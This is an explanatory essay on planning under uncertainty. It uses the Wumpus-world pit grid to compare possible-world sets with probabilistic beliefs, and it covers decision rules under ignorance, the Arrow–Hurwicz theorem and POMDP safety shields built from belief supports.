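# Possible Worlds and Probabilities in Planning around Uncertain Hazards

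## The pit grid, possible worlds and what "safe" means

Planning under uncertainty is the study of how an agent should act when it does not know exactly what situation it is in. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a robot or a program. Often some of an agent's possible actions could cause harm, and it cannot tell from what it has seen whether they would. For example, a rescue robot may have to cross a floor that might not bear its weight, or a doctor may have to pick a drug before the allergy test comes back.

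The agent can record what it does not know in several ways. The simplest is to list every way things could be, without saying which are more likely. A fuller record gives each possibility a probability. The agent can also use something in between, either a ranking of the possibilities by plausibility, without numbers, or ranges of probability. Fuller records need more evidence, which is not always available, so it matters which decisions each kind of record can support. A small grid with hidden pits is enough to make that question precise.

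### The cave and its rules

The grid comes from the Wumpus world, a standard example in AI teaching. The computer scientist Michael Genesereth introduced it, according to the course notes *Some Questions*, and most students meet it in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Perry and Sevil (2023) trace it back to a text adventure that the game developer Yob wrote in the early 1970s. Yob wanted to avoid the square grids usual in games of the time, so he put 20 caves at the corners of a dodecahedron and ran tunnels along its edges, but the teaching version uses a square grid.

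The full example has a monster, the wumpus, somewhere in the cave and gives the agent one arrow, but the rules here leave out the monster. The cave has 16 squares in a 4 by 4 grid, and [2,1] means column 2, row 1. Some squares hold a bottomless pit, which the agent cannot see. It feels a breeze in a square if and only if a neighbouring square, directly north, south, east or west, has a pit. The agent starts in [1,1], which has no pit, and can climb out of the cave only there. A piece of gold lies somewhere in the cave. In the lecture slides *Logical agents*, which follow the textbook's seventh chapter, the gold is worth 1000 points, and the agent loses 1000 for dying and 1 for each step. The pits never move and every step goes where the agent intends, so the agent is uncertain only about what the unvisited squares hold.

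Researchers still use the grid because a breeze reveals that a pit is near but not which neighbouring square has it. For *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), researchers drew 25 layouts, each with four pits, a wumpus and one gold square, and hid the layout from the agent. One planning method they tested looked for evidence, but then either advanced only one square before time ran out or walked into the pit beside the start. *LLM-Cave* (2025) is a text version with up to three pits, built to test whether language models can work out where the dangers are.

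### Two breezes and three unknown squares

Suppose the agent feels nothing in [1,1]. It steps up to [1,2] and feels a breeze. It goes back, steps right to [2,1], and feels a breeze there as well.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 4 | | | | |
| Row 3 | **?** | | | |
| Row 2 | visited, breeze | **?** | | |
| Row 1 | start, no breeze | visited, breeze | **?** | |

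Three unvisited squares, [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1], border the ones the agent has visited. The textbook uses this position to show a "stuck" agent, in a figure that the course handout *Details of the wumpus world calculations* (2020) reproduces.

The breeze in [1,2] means that at least one neighbouring square has a pit. The agent has already stood in [1,1], so there must be a pit in [1,3], [2,2] or both. Likewise, the breeze in [2,1] means there is a pit in [2,2], [3,1] or both. Each of these three squares either has a pit or does not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 arrangements to check.

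| Pits among the three squares | Breeze in [1,2]? | Breeze in [2,1]? | Fits what the agent felt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | no | no | no |
| [1,3] only | yes | no | no |
| [3,1] only | no | yes | no |
| [2,2] only | yes | yes | yes (world A) |
| [1,3] and [2,2] | yes | yes | yes (world B) |
| [2,2] and [3,1] | yes | yes | yes (world C) |
| [1,3] and [3,1] | yes | yes | yes (world D) |
| all three | yes | yes | yes (world E) |

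Three arrangements are ruled out and five remain. Square [2,2] has a pit in four of the five (A, B, C and E), [1,3] has one in B, D and E, and [3,1] has one in C, D and E. So each of these squares has a pit in some of the five worlds but not all of them.

A possible world is one complete way things could be that fits everything the agent has observed and knows. Strictly, A to E are groups of worlds, since each leaves open which of the other ten unvisited squares contain pits. None of those ten borders a square the agent has visited, so the breezes don't constrain them, and each group contains 2¹⁰ = 1024 pit layouts. The ten squares don't affect whether the agent falls on its next step, so for that step we can treat each group as a single world.

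### Safe in every world, or in some

The set of worlds sorts the agent's actions into three classes. An action is provably safe if it leads to no hazard in any possible world, a hazard being a state that the agent must avoid, here a square with a pit. It is certainly unsafe if it leads to a hazard in every possible world. If it leads to a hazard in some worlds but not in all, it is possibly unsafe. In symbols, let $W$ be the set of worlds and $U(a)$ the worlds in $W$ where action $a$ leads to a hazard:

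- provably safe: $U(a) = \emptyset$
- certainly unsafe: $U(a) = W$
- possibly unsafe: anything in between.

Stepping into [1,3], [2,2] or [3,1] may be unsafe. *Logical agents* describes the position as having "no safe actions", which is a little too strong because it is true only of exploring. The agent can still go back through visited squares and climb out at [1,1], losing a few points and getting no gold. It can therefore choose between risking a pit and accepting a small, certain loss.

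The word "provably" is literal here. Logicians collect the rules and the observations into a knowledge base, a set of sentences that the agent takes to be true. The knowledge base entails a sentence if the sentence is true in every world where the knowledge base is true. For a grid like this one, checking the worlds one by one is sound, meaning it establishes only entailed sentences, and complete, meaning it establishes all of them. So there is a proof that a square has no pit exactly when the square has no pit in any world where the knowledge base is true. The number of candidate worlds doubles with each additional unknown square, and the method can't avoid this growth in the worst case.

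Failing to prove a square safe is different from proving it dangerous. The slides give an example from one move earlier in a similar walk. The agent has felt nothing in [1,1] and a breeze in [2,1], and has not yet been to [1,2]. Of the eight possible arrangements of pits in [1,2], [2,2] and [3,1], three fit these observations: a pit only in [2,2], only in [3,1], or in both. The square [1,2] is clear in all three, so it is provably safe. The agent can't prove either that [2,2] is safe or that it contains a pit.

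Adding the wumpus back to the grid gives an example of a certainly unsafe action. *Exercise 7.1* in AIMA-exercises reproduces a textbook exercise in which an agent has felt nothing in [1,1], a breeze in [2,1] and a stench in [1,2]. A stench means that the wumpus is in an adjacent square. The unknown squares are again [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1]. Each may hold a pit and at most one holds the wumpus, which makes 32 candidate worlds, but only one fits what the agent felt. There is no breeze in [1,2], so [1,3] and [2,2] have no pits and the breeze in [2,1] must come from [3,1]. There is no stench in [2,1], so the wumpus is not in [2,2] or [3,1] and must be in [1,3]. Stepping into [2,2] is therefore provably safe, and stepping into either of the others is certainly unsafe. The agent in the pit grid visits the same squares but is much worse informed, because it feels two breezes instead of a breeze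 and a stench.

What an observation does is remove worlds. When the agent observes $o$, the new set is

$$W' = \{\, w \in W : \text{the agent would observe } o \text{ in } w \,\}.$$

Before the agent senses anything, each of the 15 squares other than the start may have a pit, which gives 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible layouts. The start square has no breeze, which clears [1,2] and [2,1] and cuts the number to 8192. The breeze in [1,2] removes only the layouts where [1,3] and [2,2] are both clear, a quarter of those left, leaving 6144. The breeze in [2,1] cuts the number to 5120, made up of cases A to E with 1024 layouts each. The absence of a breeze is far more informative than a breeze, since it clears every neighbour at once, while a breeze rules out only the case in which all the neighbours are clear. Because the pits don't move, the set of possible layouts can shrink as the agent learns but never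 grow.

### Policies, beliefs and supports

So far we have considered a single step. For a whole run, the agent needs a policy, which is a rule that gives its next action for every history of actions and observations. The rule depends on the history because the agent can know different things while standing in the same square. For example, at the start in [1,1] it can safely go up, but when it is back in [1,1] after two breezes, it can't see anything new without risking a pit.

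One simple policy for the grid is to enter an unvisited square only if it is provably safe, and to climb out once no such square is left. *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing* (2019) tested a similar policy on larger Wumpus grids. The agent took the lowest-cost safe path to the nearest square that might hold the gold, where "safe" meant known to contain neither pit nor wumpus. It failed on some grids. A SAT solver (a program that checks whether any arrangement satisfies a set of logical conditions) then showed that each of those grids was unsolvable given the information the agent had gathered. Better deduction would not have helped, and an agent would have had to risk entering a square not known to be safe to get the gold.

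A policy can also rely on what the agent will find out later, which a set of worlds alone does not show. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) gives the example of a father whose parcel is at one of two post offices. While planning, he cannot tell whether he will have the parcel after trying the first office, but he knows he will be able to tell once he has tried. Bolander calls this plan-time uncertainty. Run-time uncertainty persists while the plan is being carried out, like the father's when he has arrived at the first office but not yet asked for the parcel. In the pit grid, an agent about to step into [2,1] is uncertain only at plan time about whether there is a breeze there. Which of A to E is the real world is uncertain at run time too, and will stay so however often the agent walks round its three visited squares, because it would feel the same breezes each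 time. Only stepping into one of the unknown squares can bring new information about them.

The standard mathematical model of a run is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions and the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another, usually with points for what happens on the way. If the agent has a map of the pits and the gold, the grid is an MDP. The state is the agent's square plus whether it is carrying the gold, and going up from [1,1] leads to [1,2] with probability 1. On a slippery floor, the same move might lead to [1,2] with probability 0.9 and to [2,1] with probability 0.1, so a path beside a pit would be risky even with a perfect map.

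Without the map the grid is a partially observable MDP, or POMDP: an MDP whose state the agent cannot see and must infer from observations. The state now includes the whole layout of pits, and the breezes are the observations. In a POMDP the agent usually carries a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in. The support of a belief is the set of states to which it gives more than zero probability; in other words, a belief with its numbers removed. (Bolander and many other planning researchers use "belief state" for a plain set of worlds, with no numbers in it at all. In the POMDP literature a belief always has numbers.)

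The set of possible worlds alone, without their probabilities, doesn't show which square is most dangerous. Two beliefs about the stuck position can have the same support, worlds A to E, and still rank the squares differently. The hazard probability of an action is the probability, given the agent's observations, that the action leads to a hazard, and it equals the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in $U(a)$. Suppose the first belief gives probability 0.6 to world A, whose single pit is in [2,2], and 0.1 to each of the other four worlds. Stepping into [2,2] then has a hazard probability of 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.9, while [1,3] and [3,1] each have 0.3. Suppose the second belief gives 0.6 to world D, which has pits in [1,3] and [3,1], and 0.1 to each of the others. The hazard probability is then 0.4 for [2,2] and 0.8 for each of the other two squares, so the most dangerous square under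 the first belief is the least dangerous under the second.

The textbook's belief differs from both of these. *Uncertainty*, a lecture by Chiarandini built on Russell and Norvig's slides, gives the pit probabilities in the textbook's position as 0.86 for [2,2] and 0.31 for each of the other two squares. These figures depend on an assumption about how often squares have pits, which the agent did not learn from any breeze.

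### The question

One way to deal with possibly unsafe actions is to exclude them from the problem. *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions* (2014) describes a Wumpus grid with two monsters, each in one of two squares, so the agent starts with four possible worlds and no probabilities. The agent can move into a square only if the square is safe, so it can never die and the grid has no dead ends. The researchers call a version without that condition more natural, and in that version the agent can die.

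In the stuck position, such a rule would send the agent home, which may be right. But it would do the same if the chance of a pit in [1,3] were one in a million, and whether the gold was worth a thousand points or a billion. Chiarandini makes this criticism using a trip to the airport. Leaving 25 minutes before the flight will provably get you there only if there is no accident on the bridge, no rain, no flat tyre and so on, and such conclusions are "too weak for decision making". Leaving 24 hours ahead would almost guarantee that you arrive on time, but you would have to spend a night in the terminal.

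Based on the set of possible worlds alone, [1,3], [2,2] and [3,1] are all possibly unsafe, as is almost everything an agent does outside a puzzle. Can the set still help the agent choose among the three squares, or between any of them and the way out? If not, what is the least the agent has to add?

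## Choosing an action from a set of worlds alone

An agent in the stuck position knows that the real world is one of A to E and which outcomes it prefers. Economists and philosophers call a choice based on only this information a decision under ignorance, as opposed to a decision under risk, where the agent also has probabilities. They have proposed rules for decisions under ignorance since the 1940s, and four of these rules can be applied to the pit grid.

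Every rule requires the outcome of each action in each world. The scores are still 1000 for the gold and −1000 for death. We assume that climbing out scores 0, ignoring the few steps it takes, and that an agent that survives its next step will find the gold and escape. The second assumption overstates the value of moving to any of the three squares, but it keeps the table small.

| Action | A: pit in [2,2] | B: pits in [1,3], [2,2] | C: pits in [2,2], [3,1] | D: pits in [1,3], [3,1] | E: pits in all three |
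|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter [1,3] | 1000 | −1000 | 1000 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Enter [2,2] | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 | 1000 | −1000 |
| Enter [3,1] | 1000 | 1000 | −1000 | −1000 | −1000 |
| Climb out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Four rules for the stuck position

One action dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every world and better in at least one. An agent can rule out dominated actions without any probabilities, but none of the four actions here is dominated, because each has a better outcome than all the others in some world: [1,3] in C, [2,2] in D, [3,1] in B, and climbing out in E.

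Under maximin, a rule proposed by the statistician Abraham Wald, an agent chooses the action whose worst outcome is best. If $u(a,w)$ is the value of the outcome of action $a$ in world $w$, the agent picks the action with the highest $\min_{w \in W} u(a,w)$. The worst outcome of entering any of the three squares is −1000 and the worst outcome of climbing out is 0, so the agent climbs out. The size of the prize makes no difference, because the worst case never includes the gold. An agent using maximin never takes a possibly unsafe step, because the worst outcome of such a step is always death and the agent can always leave instead.

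Minimax regret compares each outcome with what the agent could have had. The regret of an action in a world is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome available there:

$$R(a,w) = \max_{a'} u(a',w) - u(a,w)$$

The agent picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. In world A, entering [2,2] kills the agent, whereas entering [1,3] would have led to the gold, so the regret of entering [2,2] is 2000. The other two squares also have a largest regret of 2000. Climbing out has a largest regret of 1000, so the agent again leaves. A larger prize wouldn't change this choice, because it would raise the regret of entering the wrong square by as much as the regret of leaving.

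Under minimax regret, unlike maximin, adding an option that the agent doesn't take can change its choice between the other options. Suppose that the gold is worth 2000 and that rubble blocks [2,2] and [3,1]. The agent's largest regret is 1000 if it enters [1,3] (it dies when it could have left) and 2000 if it climbs out, so it enters. If [3,1] is clear instead, the agent could have reached the gold that way in world B, so the largest regret of entering [1,3] rises to 3000 and the agent climbs out.

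The Hurwicz rule takes account of the best outcome as well as the worst. The agent chooses a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 and gives each action the score

$$H(a) = \alpha \max_{w \in W} u(a,w) + (1-\alpha) \min_{w \in W} u(a,w)$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the rule is maximin. In the table, each of the three squares scores $2000\alpha - 1000$, so the agent explores if $\alpha$ is above one half. If the gold is worth a billion, an $\alpha$ of about one in a million is enough. So the size of the prize affects the choice, but $\alpha$ describes the agent's optimism and gives no information about the pits.

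None of these rules distinguishes between the three squares. Square [2,2] is deadly in four worlds and [1,3] in only three, yet they have the same worst outcome, best outcome and largest regret. The same happens when only survival counts, with death scored 0 and survival 1. Each square then has a worst outcome of 0, a best outcome of 1 and a largest regret of 1. Climbing out scores 1 in every world, so it dominates all three squares, and the agent climbs out under every rule except a Hurwicz rule with $\alpha = 1$, which ties all four actions.

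### The Arrow and Hurwicz theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule would break the tie. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz proved that no rule can, if it meets four conditions that look modest. Hurwicz circulated a first version in 1951 and Arrow seems to have helped him tidy it up later, according to the blog post *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty*, which gives a short proof. Arrow and Hurwicz (1977), in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*, wanted the conditions to express the idea that the agent has no prior information favouring any world. As Maskin (1979), in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, restates them, they concern a rule that picks one or more permitted actions from every menu:

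- **Consistency across menus.** If the rule permits an action on a large menu, it also permits it on any smaller menu that contains it. If it permits two actions on a small menu, then on a larger one it permits both or neither. Together these mean that the rule ranks all actions in a single order, with ties.
- **Relabelling worlds.** Renaming the worlds makes no difference to which actions the rule permits.
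- **Merging worlds.** If every action on the menu has the same outcome in one world as in another, the agent can treat the two as one world and the rule still permits the same actions.
- **Dominance, in a weak form.** If the rule permits an action, it also permits any other action on the menu that does at least as well in every world.

The theorem is that a rule meets all four conditions if and only if it ranks actions by their worst and best outcomes alone, and never ranks an action lower because its worst or best outcome is better. Maximin and the Hurwicz rule are in this class, but minimax regret isn't, because its ranking of two actions can depend on which other actions are available.

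We can apply the proof to the grid by listing each action's outcomes in worlds A to E, with 1 for survival and 0 for death. Entering [2,2] gives (0, 0, 0, 1, 0), and entering [1,3] gives (1, 0, 1, 0, 0). A hypothetical step S that is deadly only in world D gives (1, 1, 1, 0, 1).

1. Compare [2,2] with S. Each has a single outcome across A, B, C and E, so the agent can merge those four worlds into one. Two worlds remain, in which [2,2] gives (0, 1) and S gives (1, 0). Swapping the labels turns each action into the other, so they tie.
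2. S does at least as well as [1,3] in every world, so by dominance it ranks at least as high.
3. Swapping the labels A and D turns [2,2] into (1, 0, 0, 0, 0), which must have the same rank. Since [1,3] does at least as well as that in every world, it ranks at least as high as [2,2].

So [1,3] ranks no lower than [2,2] and no higher than S. Since [2,2] and S tie, all three tie. The same argument works with any worst and best outcomes in place of 0 and 1, so the outcomes between them don't affect the ranking.

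Step S is deadly in one of five worlds and [2,2] in the other four. With a million worlds, the same argument would rank an action that kills in one world equal to an action that kills in 999,999. An agent that meets the four conditions must therefore treat a one-in-a-million danger and a near-certain one alike if their best and worst outcomes match, and either accept both or refuse both.

*Gustafsson on decision-making under ignorance*, by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, illustrates this with an example. You find a discarded plastic bag in a park, and someone offers you a million pounds unless it contains a red tetrahedron with the letters R.H.S. on it in green ink, in which case you pay a penny. An agent using maximin declines. An agent using a Hurwicz rule with even a small weight on the best outcome accepts, which seems an improvement. If the terms are reversed, you win the million only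 if the tetrahedron is there and otherwise pay the penny. The best and worst outcomes are the same as before, so every rule covered by the theorem ranks the two deals equally.

The theorem doesn't need numerical values. Maskin noted that it still holds if the agent can only rank outcomes from worse to better, and he found it odd to assume axioms about lotteries in a theory meant to do without probabilities. Numbers do matter for picking out one rule within the class. In *Games Against Nature* (1951), the mathematician John Milnor studied which further conditions would single out a rule. As Maskin reports the results, the Hurwicz rule follows from consistency across menus, relabelling and merging, together with three more requirements: an action that is better in every world must rank strictly higher, small changes in the values must not cause jumps, and rescaling the values must make no difference.

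To derive maximin, Milnor replaced the rescaling requirement with a rule that if two actions tie, an action whose value in every world is the average of theirs is at least as good. Actions with values (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) tie because relabelling the worlds turns one into the other. Their average, (0, ½, ½), must therefore be at least as good as either, although its best outcome is only half as good. Repeating the step brings the best outcome as close to 0 as one likes without making the action any worse, so only the worst outcome can matter.

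The same result holds for an agent with even less information. In *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010) considered an agent that knows which outcomes each action may have but not in which worlds they occur. They assumed consistency across menus, and that if every outcome of one action is at least as good as every outcome of another, adding the same extra outcome to both can't make the first action rank below the second. Suppose an action has worst outcome $m$, best outcome $M$ and others in between. Its outcomes other than $M$ are all at least as good as $m$, so adding $M$ to both shows that the action is at least as good as one whose only outcomes are $m$ and $M$. Its outcomes other than $m$ are all no better than $M$, so adding $m$ to both shows that the action is also no better than the one with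 only $m$ and $M$. The two actions therefore tie, and again only the extremes count. In the pit grid, such an agent would list death and survival for all three squares and couldn't tell them apart.

### Testing the premises

Suppose a plank lies diagonally across [2,2], with its ends resting on [1,3] and [3,1]. If [2,2] has a pit, the plank holds only in world A, where both of those squares have solid floors. Entering [2,2] is therefore safe in A and D with the plank, but only in D without it. Because the plank helps in one world and has no downside, an agent that cares about survival ought to prefer having it. But by the theorem, entering [2,2] with the plank and entering it without the plank tie.

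The weak form of dominance allows that tie, because it only says that the better action can't rank lower. Strong dominance says that the better action must rank higher. Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, proved that no rule can satisfy strong dominance together with relabelling, merging, transitivity and the requirement that adding an option never changes how two others compare. Every rule therefore has to give something up:

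| Rule | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Maximin | strong dominance |
| Hurwicz rule | strong dominance |
| Minimax regret | strong dominance and consistency across menus |
| Leximin (maximin, with ties broken by the next-worst outcome, and so on) | merging worlds |
| Treating all worlds as equally probable | merging worlds |

Schwarz notes that philosophers have disputed several of these conditions. Some hold that a risk-averse person may reasonably violate strong dominance, and others that a polite person's choices may depend on what other options are available. But he adds that the theorem applies whatever the agent cares about. Neither objection applies to an agent that only wants as much pleasure as possible, and it still can't satisfy all the conditions.

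*Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) identifies a limit to relabelling. Its example is a firm that faces either a recession or a boom, where the best possible profit in the recession is below the worst possible profit in the boom. No profit possible in one world is possible in the other, so there are no outcomes to swap, and Milnor's conditions no longer force the firm to use maximin. It could ignore the recession and maximise its worst profit in the boom. Puppe and Schlag proved that, with one further condition, maximin is again the only rule left once the ranges of possible payoffs overlap. They overlap in the pit grid because the agent can either die or survive in each of worlds A to E, so this exception does not apply.

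Merging is therefore the condition that most needs scrutiny. Without it, a rule can respond to how many worlds are bad. Leximin does so without probabilities. Entering [2,2] is fatal in four worlds and entering [1,3] in only three, so leximin prefers [1,3]. Maskin proved that leximin and its optimistic mirror image are the only rules that remain if one drops merging, adopts strong dominance, ignores worlds in which all the actions have equal outcomes, and uses only the ranking of outcomes. The blog post *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion* offers another rule, which sorts an action's outcomes from worst to best and gives each position its own weight. Under this rule, [1,3] beats [2,2] if the second-best position has any weight.

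### Counting worlds

An agent can break the tie by counting worlds, but doing so implicitly assigns them equal probabilities. There is a pit in [2,2] in four of the five worlds and in [1,3] in only three, so counting favors [1,3]. If each world has a probability of one fifth, these counts correspond to hazard probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. Choosing the square that is hazardous in the fewest worlds always gives the same answer as choosing the square with the lowest hazard probability under a uniform belief.

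Some writers defend giving every world the same probability when you know nothing that favours one over another. Decision theorists call this the Laplace rule or the principle of insufficient reason. Sinn (1980) argued that it is the wise course under complete ignorance.

But the count depends on how finely the agent describes the worlds. Suppose it records not only where the pits are but also whether each square without a pit has a stone or sand floor. Two of the three squares in world A have no pit, so A becomes four worlds. B, C and D each have one such square and become two worlds apiece, while E remains one. Of these 11 worlds, 9 have a pit in [2,2] and 5 have one in [1,3], so the hazard probabilities are now 0.82 and 0.45. With four kinds of floor, there are 29 worlds and the probabilities are 0.86 and 0.31, which happen to match the textbook's. The probabilities change even though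 the agent has seen nothing new and the type of floor doesn't affect whether it falls.

Describing the worlds differently can even reverse which square has a pit in more of them. If the agent records the floor of [2,2] but of no other square, and distinguishes three kinds of floor, then world D, the only one without a pit in [2,2], splits into three. Now 4 of the 7 worlds have a pit in [2,2], and 5 of the 7 have one in [1,3]. Gustafsson gives a similar example in which one option is worth 8 in the first state and 2 in the second, and another is worth 1 and 7. The first option has the higher average, 5 against 4, but splitting the second state into two duplicates reverses this to 4 against 5.

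Arrow and Hurwicz avoided the problem through the merging condition, which amounts to not assuming a fixed list of states. Gustafsson instead looks for a principled way to divide up the states. Every rule he finds plausible depends on that division, so he thinks the dependence can't be a special objection to equal probabilities. He suggests treating two states as distinct if and only if some possible option would have different outcomes in them. He concedes that this would probably make the number of states enormous. Stone and sand floors, for instance, would count as different states because somebody could bet on which it is.

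Schwarz doubts that the suggestion leads to sensible choices. Suppose you have seen 1000 ravens, all black, and can bet on whether the next one will be black. There are more ways of not being black than of being black, so counting the ways would have you bet against it. He thinks the principle does better in a version that draws on the philosopher Roger White. This version gives two states equal probability only if the evidence is neutral between them. But an agent that follows it has to work out what its evidence supports, form degrees of belief and then act on them, so Schwarz no longer considers it a rule for decisions under ignorance.

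### Behaviour that fits maximin or regret

The rules so far derive a choice from known values. In *An Axiomatic Treatment of Three Qualitative Decision Criteria*, the computer scientists Brafman and Tennenholtz instead started from a complete record of behaviour, which lists the action an agent takes for every set of worlds it might be left with. They asked when there are values $u(a,w)$ that would make maximin produce exactly that record. Storing the values can take much less space than storing the record. With four actions and five worlds, the record has 31 entries, one for each non-empty set, but there are only 20 values. With four actions and 20 worlds, the record has over a million entries and there are 80 values.

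If the agent has only two actions, it is necessary and sufficient that its behaviour be closed under unions. This means that if the agent takes an action when its set of worlds is $U$, and also when it is $V$, it must take that action when the set is $U \cup V$. In one of their examples, Alex likes only Swiss chocolate. He would eat an unmarked bar if he knew it came from either Switzerland or France, or from either Switzerland or any other single country. By closure under unions, he must still eat it when it could come from any of six countries including Switzerland, even though he dislikes chocolate from the other five. The condition combines merging worlds with closure under unions of sets that don't overlap. The latter is close to a classic principle of the statistician Leonard Savage, which says that if you would do the same thing whichever of two possibilities turned out to be true,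 you should do it without waiting to find out.

With more than two actions, the behaviour must also be closed under chains, a condition like transitivity for dislikes. Suppose someone prefers skiing to walking in snow, prefers walking to skiing in rain, and walks when unsure whether it will snow or rain. Brafman and Tennenholtz say that this person dislikes skiing in the rain more than walking in the snow. If the same person dislikes jogging in warm weather more than skiing in the rain, they must also dislike jogging in warm weather more than walking in the snow. So if they prefer walking when it is warm and jogging when it snows, they must walk when they don't know whether it will be warm or snowy.

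Brafman and Tennenholtz also proved that behaviour fits maximin if and only if it fits minimax regret, though usually with different values. So an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether an agent that turns back from pits is guarding against the worst outcome or against regret.

The Hurwicz rule can't generally be fitted in this way, because it violates the principle even for sets that don't overlap. Suppose $\alpha = ½$ and there are four worlds, in which one action is worth 3, 3, 0 and 3 and another is worth 0, 5, 0 and 2. If the agent knows that it is in one of the first two worlds, the first action scores 3 and the second 2.5. If it knows that it is in one of the last two, the first action scores 1.5 and the second 1. If it knows neither, the first action scores 1.5 and the second 2.5, so the preference reverses. For a single step this looks like a defect, but Brafman and Tennenholtz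 note that the principle no longer holds in general for plans of several steps, during which the agent may learn something.

Brafman and Tennenholtz assign values to pairs of actions and worlds, whereas Arrow and Hurwicz assign them to outcomes. An agent that prefers [1,3] to [2,2] in the stuck position can therefore still be consistent with maximin, as long as dying in [2,2] has a lower value than dying in [1,3]. Brafman and Tennenholtz acknowledge that such values can reflect how likely a world is as well as how bad the outcome would be. If death is equally bad in every square and every world, maximin again ranks the three squares equally.

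## When a set of worlds is enough

An agent that accepts no risk does not need to know whether [1,3] is more dangerous than [2,2], because it will enter neither. The same holds for runs of any length, and for agents whose actions have random effects, provided the task requires the agent to reach a goal with probability one and a hazard with probability zero. Computer scientists call this requirement an almost-sure reach-avoid specification.

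### Two beliefs with the same support

A belief is winning if some policy starting from it reaches the goal with probability one and a hazard with probability zero. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) builds on the fact that whether a belief is winning depends only on its support.

A short calculation shows why. Take a policy that wins from a belief $b$, and let $P_s(\text{hazard})$ be the probability that an agent following it reaches a hazard if the run starts in state $s$. The agent does not know $s$, so its overall probability is an average over its belief:

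$$P_b(\text{hazard}) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, P_s(\text{hazard})$$

No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is zero only if $P_s(\text{hazard})$ is zero for every state in the support. The probability of reaching the goal is also a weighted average over these states, and because no probability exceeds one, the average is one only if the probability is one from every state in the support. The policy therefore wins from each state in the support, and it still wins however the agent redistributes its probability among those states.

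The two earlier beliefs about the stuck position, one with 0.6 on world A and the other with 0.6 on world D, differ on which square is the most dangerous. But both have A to E as their support, so the agent can do the same tasks of this form under either belief.

The calculation also covers smaller supports, because a policy that wins from each of five states wins from any two of them. An observation that removes worlds therefore never turns a winning position into a losing one. The union of two winning supports, however, is winning only if a single policy wins from both. If the agent knew it was in world B, it could step safely into [3,1], and if it knew it was in world C, it could step safely into [1,3]. If it knows only that it is in B or C, none of the three squares is provably safe.

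The transition probabilities don't matter either. A run that reaches a hazard does so after a finite number of steps, and any finite sequence of possible steps has a probability above zero. So the probability of reaching a hazard is zero exactly when no possible run leads to one. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (2025) applies this argument to models like the pit grid, where the agent doesn't know which of several environments is the real one. Until the agent rules one out, it can use any action that keeps it safe in all of them.

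Reaching a goal with probability one is slightly weaker than being certain to reach it. A robot on a slippery ramp could in principle slide back every time it tried to climb, but the probability of this is zero. Suppose that, from wherever it is, the robot reaches the goal within the next $N$ steps with probability at least $p > 0$. Then the probability that it has not reached the goal after $kN$ steps is at most $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. A more slippery ramp lowers $p$ and makes the climb take longer, but the robot still reaches the top with probability one as long as $p$ stays above zero.

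### From supports to a shield

Since only supports matter, a computer can work out in advance which situations are winning:

1. Draw a graph whose nodes are the supports. From support $b$, an action $a$ leads to one new support for each observation the agent might make next. The new support contains every state that $a$ could lead to from some state in $b$ and that fits the observation.
2. Delete every support that contains a hazard.
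3. At each remaining support, delete every action that could lead to a deleted support.
4. Delete every support that contains a state from which the remaining actions offer no possible path to the goal.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

Junges and colleagues call any set of winning supports a winning region. The supports that remain after this procedure form the largest winning region. If the agent only has to avoid hazards, step 4 simplifies to deleting every support that has no actions left.

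Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) point out in *Revelations* that the arrows between supports can mislead, so Step 4 has to check each state in a support. Suppose an agent faces a door that is either stiff or painted on the wall. A push opens a stiff door half the time and never opens a painted one. After a failed push, both possibilities remain, so the support is unchanged and still has an arrow to "through the door". Someone who looked only at the arrows would conclude that the agent is bound to get through eventually, but if the door is painted on the wall, it never will.

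A shield is a component that blocks or replaces an agent's actions when they would break a safety rule. Given a winning region $W$, the shield permits these actions at support $b$:

$$\text{shield}(b) = \{\, a : \text{every support that } a \text{ can lead to from } b \text{ is in } W \,\}$$

The agent keeps track of its support, the set of worlds that are still possible, and chooses freely among the actions that are not blocked, even at random. Any of these actions is enough if it only has to avoid hazards, but to reach the goal it must also not put off the useful actions for ever. Junges and colleagues prove that it reaches the goal with probability one if it keeps trying every permitted action, as an agent that chooses at random does.

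Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) give an example in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* of a robot with noisy sensors on a slippery 6 by 6 grid. Each move takes the robot one square with probability 0.8 and two squares with probability 0.2. After the first move, it may be in column 2 or column 3 of the top row, and there is an obstacle in column 5. Moving east could take the robot to the obstacle only if it is in column 3 and overshoots, so the hazard probability is at most 0.2, but the shield still blocks the move.

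The construction needs a map of which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, work out how accurate the map has to be. If the agent only has to avoid hazards, the map must include every transition that can happen, but it may also include some that never do. Extra transitions enlarge the agent's support, and a policy that is safe for a large support is safe for any part of it. If the agent also has to reach a goal, the map must be exact, because otherwise the only path to the goal on the map might use a transition that never happens.

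### The shield in the cave

Suppose the agent in the pit grid must bring the gold out of the cave. After it feels two breezes, its support is not winning, because any policy that gets the gold must enter [1,3], [2,2] or [3,1], and each of these might contain a pit. No route to the gold is provably safe, whatever the probabilities of the possible worlds are.

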